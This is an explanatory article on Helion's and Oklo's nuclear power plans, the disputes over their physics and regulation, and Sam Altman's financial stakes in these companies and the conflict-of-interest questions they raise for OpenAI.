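In the summer of 2025, Helion still said that Orion would supply Microsoft by 2028. Helion's page about Orion, *The world's first fusion power plant*, now promises only "initial operations" in that year. Jackie Siebens, Helion's public affairs director, told a conference in 2026 that "in no universe" would the plant reach 50 MW in 2028. Neuhauser reports that full power will not come before 2029 or 2030. According to Siebens, the contract requires Orion to connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028, but neither company has made clear whether the plant must supply electricity by then. Helion might therefore meet the deadline with a machine that generates very little electricity.

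Orion also has to pulse far more often than its predecessors. Trenta completed 10,000 high-power pulses over two years. At ten pulses a second, a power plant would fire that many in about 17 minutes and more than 300 million in a year of continuous running. Helion has replaced research-grade switches with solid-state ones that can survive hundreds of millions of pulses, but the coils and chamber walls also have to last.

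Even at full power, Orion would produce about 5 percent of what the computing hardware at the largest AI data centre could draw in November 2026. Supplying Stargate's planned 9 GW would take 180 plants the size of Orion. Helion hopes to build its generators in factories, which could speed up construction once one works. Troy Carter, who directs fusion research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, told Scientific American that a pilot plant in the 2030s was feasible. On that timetable, fusion is unlikely to supply a noticeable share of AI's power before the mid-2030s.

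### The dispute over the physics

The physicist John Slough co-founded Helion and did much of the research that led to it, but has since split with the company. He thinks firing FRCs together at extreme speed and compressing them makes them so unstable that they suffer a "catastrophic" loss of the magnetic field that holds them together. He also considers it physically implausible that Helion's design could reach the heat and confinement needed for helium-3. Kirtley replies that Slough relies on "dated" one-dimensional models and that many instabilities don't have time to grow during such a short pulse.

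Helion's prototypes give this reply some support, since they have kept plasmas going for more than a millisecond. But larger plasmas are harder to keep stable. *Fundamental Scaling of Adiabatic Compression of Field Reversed Configuration Thermonuclear Fusion Plasmas* (Kirtley and Milroy, 2023) uses a measure called s, roughly the number of ion orbits that fit between the magnetic centre of the ring and its edge. Kirtley and Milroy expect an FRC not to tip over if s divided by its elongation (how long and thin it is) stays below 3. A larger plasma has a higher s, so Helion also has to make it longer, and Helion acknowledges that an overly long plasma may break up. Trenta's stability is therefore limited evidence about Orion's. *Hybrid simulations of FRC merging and compression* (2025) adds that Trenta's fusion performance still fell short of what a viable power source would need.

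Karl Lackner of the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics and his colleagues dispute a different part of the design. Their comments on Kirtley and Milroy's paper appeared in February 2026 in the Journal of Fusion Energy, which had first published the paper. Kirtley and Milroy assume that the ions can stay much hotter than the electrons, and they report that Helion has achieved ion temperatures up to ten times the electron temperature. The difference matters because a magnetic field can hold only a certain amount of pressure, and hot electrons use up some of it without fusing. In the paper's formula, fusion power is proportional to 1/(1 + θ)², where θ is the electron temperature divided by the ion temperature. With the field and the ion temperature fixed, ions ten times as hot as the electrons give about 3.3 times as much fusion power as equal temperatures. Cooler electrons also radiate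 less energy.

Lackner's group argues that collisions pass heat from ions to electrons, which makes the requirements "much more demanding" than Helion's analysis suggests. Helion answers that the ions only have to stay hotter than the electrons until the pulse ends. Kirtley and Milroy estimate that the two temperatures take 1 to 100 milliseconds to even out, depending on the density, so a pulse of less than a millisecond could be quick enough.

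That answer is weaker if the plasma has to last longer than Helion plans. The French plasma physicist Timothée Nicolas concluded in another 2026 paper that a reactor like Polaris probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to overcome its losses. The paper appears to be *The Challenge for Adiabatically Heated FRC Based D-He Fusion*, also in the Journal of Fusion Energy. It calculates that such a reactor needs confinement times of more than 10 milliseconds if its peak magnetic field is below 25 tesla. Helion's *Engineered for power generation* describes magnets of more than 15 tesla, and the company expects to need confinement times of hundreds of microseconds to a few milliseconds. Over 10 milliseconds or more, the electrons could have time to catch up with the ions in temperature.

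The same paper finds that most of the magnetic energy goes into the field around the plasma instead of heating it, so losing a small percentage of that field's energy could outweigh what fusion adds. Nicolas told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seemed "wrong by orders of magnitude", though he described himself as on the pessimistic side about fusion companies in general. His calculation assumes ordinary thermal reaction rates, whereas Kirtley and Milroy write that pulsed machines contain extra very fast ions, which fuse more readily. On losses, Helion cites projections of more than 95 percent recovery with modern electronics.

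Outsiders cannot settle these disagreements because Helion publishes very little peer-reviewed data on how its plasma performs. Carter considers direct recovery a real advantage if it works, but told Scientific American that it is "hard to fully assess where they're headed" without more data. Helion says it shares some results through publications, conferences and direct discussions with experts, and keeps other data proprietary. It has good reason to protect its circuit designs, but it could publish how much energy enters and leaves a Polaris pulse without revealing them. Until it does, the critics' calculations deserve more weight than Helion's projections, especially since the company has already missed its own date for net electricity.

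### Oklo's reactor and its regulators

Oklo's power plant, Aurora, is an advanced fission design. In most nuclear plants, water cools the fuel and also slows the neutrons that split uranium atoms, because slow neutrons split them more easily. Aurora is a fast reactor, which doesn't slow the neutrons and so needs more concentrated fuel. Liquid sodium carries the heat away without slowing the neutrons much, and a turbine turns the heat into electricity. Sodium stays liquid up to about 880°C, so the reactor doesn't need the high pressure that keeps very hot water from boiling.

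The US government ran a reactor of this kind, Experimental Breeder Reactor II, in Idaho from 1964 to 1994. In tests in 1986, it shut itself down safely after operators cut off the flow of coolant. But sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, argued in a 2021 report that sodium-cooled fast reactors were not clearly safer than ordinary ones, partly because their power can rise quickly if the sodium overheats and boils. The Idaho tests are good evidence for that reactor, but Oklo still has to show that its larger design behaves as well.

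In January 2022 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) refused Oklo's first application, for a much smaller Aurora reactor in Idaho, because the company had not provided enough information about possible accidents and safety systems. The commission did not find the reactor unsafe, and it left Oklo free to apply again.

Oklo has since sought authorisation for its first Aurora plant, at Idaho National Laboratory, from the Department of Energy instead. The department approved the plant's preliminary safety analysis in June 2026, which World Nuclear News' *DOE approval milestone for Oklo reactor* (2026) calls a major step towards authorisation. Oklo still needs further approvals before it can run the plant. In 2025, it hoped to start the plant in late 2027 or early 2028. The department's route may be faster, but it is less independent because the department is now also trying to speed up the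 kind of projects it authorises. Congress created the NRC in the 1970s to separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion.

Oklo has shown that it can build quickly under this system. Its Groves test reactor in Texas first sustained a chain reaction in August 2026, less than a year after construction began, and the department cleared it for unrestricted operations in November, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026). But Groves is an isotope test reactor, so it offers little evidence that Aurora can generate electricity reliably or cheaply.

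### Fuel and the Meta project

Aurora runs on high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU). Between 5 and 20 percent of the uranium in HALEU is the easily split isotope, compared with up to about 5 percent in ordinary reactor fuel. Few companies can make it. The first Aurora will use material recovered from the old Idaho reactor, but later ones need a new supply. On 12 November 2026 Oklo (2026) announced contracts with the enrichment company Centrus for enough HALEU to run up to five Auroras for several years. Deliveries will start in 2029, and Oklo is paying part of the price in advance so that Centrus can build more enrichment capacity.

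The purchase supports a planned 1.2 GW campus in southern Ohio for Meta, which is paying Oklo in advance for electricity. When the companies announced the project in January 2026, they aimed for first power as early as 2030 and the full 1.2 GW by 2034. Oklo designs each Aurora to produce up to 75 MW, so the campus would need at least 16 of them. The Centrus contracts cover fuel for at most five, or 375 MW, and Oklo may use some of that fuel elsewhere.

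Meta's prepayment is better evidence of demand than a letter of intent, but it doesn't guarantee that Oklo will deliver on time. Fuel deliveries in 2029 leave little slack for a reactor due to start in 2030, and Oklo has not yet operated an Aurora. If everything goes to plan, the Ohio campus will produce about as much power in 2034 as OpenAI's Abilene site alone is designed to use, and all of it is meant for Meta, one of OpenAI's competitors.

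## How Altman's energy investments connect to OpenAI

Altman gains if Helion and Oklo succeed, whoever buys their electricity. He also runs OpenAI, one of the largest potential buyers, and often tells the public how much power AI will need. Critics worry that he can use both positions to raise the value of his shares.

### His stake in Helion

Altman testified in May 2026 that he was a friend of Helion's founders and first invested in the company in 2015, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). GeekWire reports that he became Helion's chairman in 2015, shortly after recruiting it into Y Combinator, which invests small sums in very young companies. In 2021 he supplied $375 million of a $500 million funding round. That $375 million alone is a quarter of the $1.5 billion Helion had raised by June 2026.

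Helion raised $425 million in January 2025 at a valuation of $5.4 billion. Its next round, in June 2026, raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion and was led by the investment firm Thrive Capital (Helion, 2026). Investors added another $35 million in September. Stenlund (2026) reports in *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag* that the US government announced plans in October to invest $175 million in return for non-voting shares. Helion would use the money to develop chips that handle its machines' huge electrical pulses.

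Altman confirmed in court that he owned about a third of Helion, a stake worth about $1.65 billion in late 2025. At the June 2026 price, it would be worth roughly $4.6 billion. The gain is on paper, since Helion is private and has no revenue, but such shares can serve as collateral without being sold. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2026 that Altman had pledged start-up shares for a credit line from JPMorgan and used it to fund further investments, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026).

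### Oklo and Exowatt

Altman also became chairman of Oklo in 2015 and later helped take it public. He and Michael Klein, a former Citigroup banker, had founded AltC, a special-purpose acquisition company. Such a company raises money on the stock market and then merges with a private business, which becomes publicly traded without the usual share sale. Confino (2023) reported AltC's planned merger with Oklo in July 2023, and the companies completed it in May 2024.

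Altman spoke in favour of fission at Davos between those two dates, when he was chairman of a fission company and a founder of the company about to merge with it.

Altman stepped down as chair of Oklo in April 2025 to avoid a conflict of interest before Oklo and OpenAI discussed a supply agreement, according to *Sam Altman Steps Down As Chair Of Nuclear Startup Oklo* (Dalton, 2025). No agreement seems to have followed by spring 2026. A document shown in court in May 2026 listed Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, and Oklo was not among those Reuters named. His last listed stake in Oklo, from March 2025, was about 6.65 million shares, or 4.8 percent of the company, according to PortfolioSavvy, but he may have sold some or all of them since.

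His solar investment is much smaller. In April 2024 the start-up Exowatt announced $20 million from investors including Altman. Its units store the sun's heat and turn it into electricity for data centres on demand. With that investment, he had a known stake in every kind of power he had recommended at Davos three months earlier: fusion, fission, and cheap solar with storage.

### Investing before ChatGPT

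Altman joined Helion and Oklo seven years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and he made his largest investment in Helion a year before the release. He therefore did not take up nuclear power to profit from the boom that ChatGPT started. His 2015 blog post also supports this, since it argued for cheap energy without mentioning AI.

The timing of the $375 million investment is weaker evidence, because by 2021 Altman had run OpenAI for two years and its researchers already knew that scaling worked. He could have foreseen that AI companies would buy a lot of electricity.

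His early conviction also does not remove his current incentive. Someone who sincerely believes in fusion and buys a third of a fusion company then has a financial reason to overstate how badly the world needs fusion.

### The power agreement with Helion

Altman testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. The companies signed a first agreement in 2024. Altman described it in court as giving OpenAI the opportunity to buy power in the future, and said that OpenAI had never bought or received any from Helion.

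On 23 March 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported advanced talks about a much larger deal that could guarantee OpenAI a share of Helion's production, initially 12.5 percent. The talks centred on the equivalent of 5 GW by 2030 and 50 GW by 2035. They concerned a basic framework, and many conditions remained, including the choice of a site.

Altman left Helion's board as the talks became public. He said he would keep a financial interest and "still be recused from negotiations", according to Business Today (2026). Some later coverage still described him as Helion's chair, including Tech Times' *Helion Raises $465 Million at $15.5 Billion* (2026) in June.

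A contract followed, though apparently not a firm order. Altman testified in May that he knew of a second agreement, made in March 2026, but was not familiar with its details. It is probably the one the Journal described, under which OpenAI can buy up to 50 GW from Helion by 2035. A right to buy would normally let OpenAI decline the power if it came late or cost too much. The companies have not made clear whether OpenAI paid for this right or must buy a minimum amount.

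The quantities are very large for a company that has never sold electricity. Helion plans for Orion to produce 50 MW, so supplying 5 GW would take 100 plants of that size, and 50 GW would take 1,000. Its earlier agreements, with Microsoft for 50 MW and with the steelmaker Nucor for a 500 MW plant, total about a ninth of OpenAI's 5 GW figure for 2030. If Orion reached full power at the start of 2030, Helion would have to complete about two more plants every week to have 100 by the end of that year.

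If 5 GW were 12.5 percent of Helion's output, the company would need to produce 40 GW by 2030, which would take 800 plants. That total is an inference from the reported figures, and Helion has not announced it as a target. Axios calls 12.5 percent the initial share, so OpenAI might be entitled to a larger one by then. BusinessGhana's *Helion in talks with OpenAi* applies the same percentage to 2035 and gets 8,000 plants, which would produce 400 GW, or about four-fifths of current average US electricity generation. These figures make more sense as a ceiling on what OpenAI may buy than as a delivery schedule.

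### How OpenAI's decisions could enrich Altman

The agreement can benefit Altman long before Helion delivers any power. Helion has cited it in conversations with prospective investors, according to Business Today's summary of the Journal's reporting. If the prospect of such a large customer persuades them to pay more for Helion's shares, Altman's shares rise in value too, even if OpenAI never buys any power. Helion's valuation nearly tripled between January 2025 and June 2026, but it is hard to tell how much the agreement contributed, because Helion had also announced the Polaris results and demand for power was growing.

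Altman had also proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion at a valuation of around $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. At that price, his own stake would have been worth about $10 billion. Helion was running low on cash and had fallen behind on its promised demonstration. OpenAI employees who reviewed the proposal doubted that the technology was viable. Some avoided an internal channel about the deal because they feared their messages could become evidence in a lawsuit.

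OpenAI declined to invest in Helion at the proposed $35 billion valuation, and would probably have overpaid if it had. Helion's next round valued it at less than half that, and the lead investor, Thrive, is closely associated with Altman, according to Business Today.

The Journal also reported that Altman asked SoftBank to back Helion while SoftBank was finalising a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. An investor in that position might find it awkward to refuse, whatever it thought of fusion.

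Altman's pay at OpenAI makes the conflict of interest worse. He holds no direct equity in the company and earned a salary of $66,000 in 2024. If OpenAI overpaid Helion by $300 million, OpenAI's shareholders would bear the loss, while Altman's one-third stake in Helion would entitle him to roughly $100 million of the gain. An executive with a large stake in OpenAI would share in the loss.

### Investigations and the Musk trial

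On 8 May 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman about possible conflicts of interest (House Oversight Committee, 2026). His committee was investigating whether executives use nonprofits' money to inflate the value of companies they hold shares in. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and Comer cited the proposed Helion investment. He asked for a briefing and for OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015.

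Ten Republican state attorneys general then asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, to examine OpenAI's documents before it sold shares to the public. In their letter, they accused Altman of a history of "self-dealing" and warned that state pension funds could bear the cost, according to Infinity Compliance's *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*. They also argued that his interests are only loosely aligned with OpenAI's because he has no direct equity in the company.

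Elon Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, raised the same subject in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Under questioning, Altman acknowledged that he had spent "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power. He did this while he chaired Helion. According to the court document, his holdings in OpenAI's business partners were worth more than $2 billion, most of it in Helion.

An advisory jury sided with OpenAI in Musk's case, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. But the case was mainly about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its founding purpose as a nonprofit, so the verdict does not establish that OpenAI's dealings with Helion were fair.

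Some of the critics have interests of their own. Musk owns a competing AI company, and Comer supported Musk's work for the Trump administration. That is good reason to be careful with their accusations, but the most important facts about Altman's stake and his role in the first Helion deal come from Altman's own testimony and financial disclosures.

### Disclosure, recusal and other buyers

Altman testified that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself where appropriate, according to The Mendocino Voice. He said he did not sign the 2024 agreement with Helion and was "recused from it on both sides." OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, told the court that Altman had been "forthright" about his outside investments.

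Altman's recusal was only partial. When asked what it meant in practice, he said it applied to "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". He could still suggest a deal with Helion and recommend it to the board, and employees who assessed the idea knew that their chief executive wanted it. However, OpenAI turned down the $500 million investment, which is the best evidence that its safeguards can work.

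If Taylor is right, disclosure has improved inside OpenAI. Some of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had complained that they knew too little about his investments to judge how he might profit from OpenAI's deals. The board that replaced them set up an audit committee to review conflicts but did not publish the details of its safeguards. Chang (2026) reports in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* that OpenAI has since filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Before selling them, it must publish a filing that describes significant deals with companies in which its executives have a large interest.

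Altman's defenders can also point out that other technology companies are buying nuclear power. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not have signed with Helion if it were not optimistic about the engineering. But Microsoft was already a major investor in OpenAI, so its choice was not fully independent of Altman. Google's agreement to buy 200 MW from Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a rival of Helion, is better evidence because Google competes with OpenAI and has no obvious reason to help Altman. Meta's advance payment to Oklo supports the same point for fission.

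These purchases show that others besides Altman think advanced nuclear power is worth betting on, but not that AI needs it. Google can reserve 200 MW of fusion power that may never arrive while relying on existing sources for its data centres.

### Why the conflict does not refute the claim

Altman's investments give him a reason to exaggerate AI's need for an energy breakthrough, so his claim is worth checking, though the investments do not make it false. People with no stake in Helion can check it by estimating how much power AI will use, how quickly companies can build gas plants and solar farms, and how much of AI's cost is electricity.

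Altman's conflict of interest matters more when outsiders cannot check his claims. Helion publishes little of its data, and Altman sat on its board for about a decade, so when he predicts a profitable fusion reactor within five years, his audience has to rely partly on his judgement of information it cannot see. He gains financially if investors believe him, so they should give that forecast less weight than one from an equally well-informed person without shares in Helion.

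Altman has also said things that do not help his investments, such as his answers to Cowen about relying on gas and about public resistance to fusion. Someone who only wanted to promote Helion would have had little reason to say them, so they make it more likely that he sincerely believes in fusion's long-term future, though he could still be wrong about when it will arrive.
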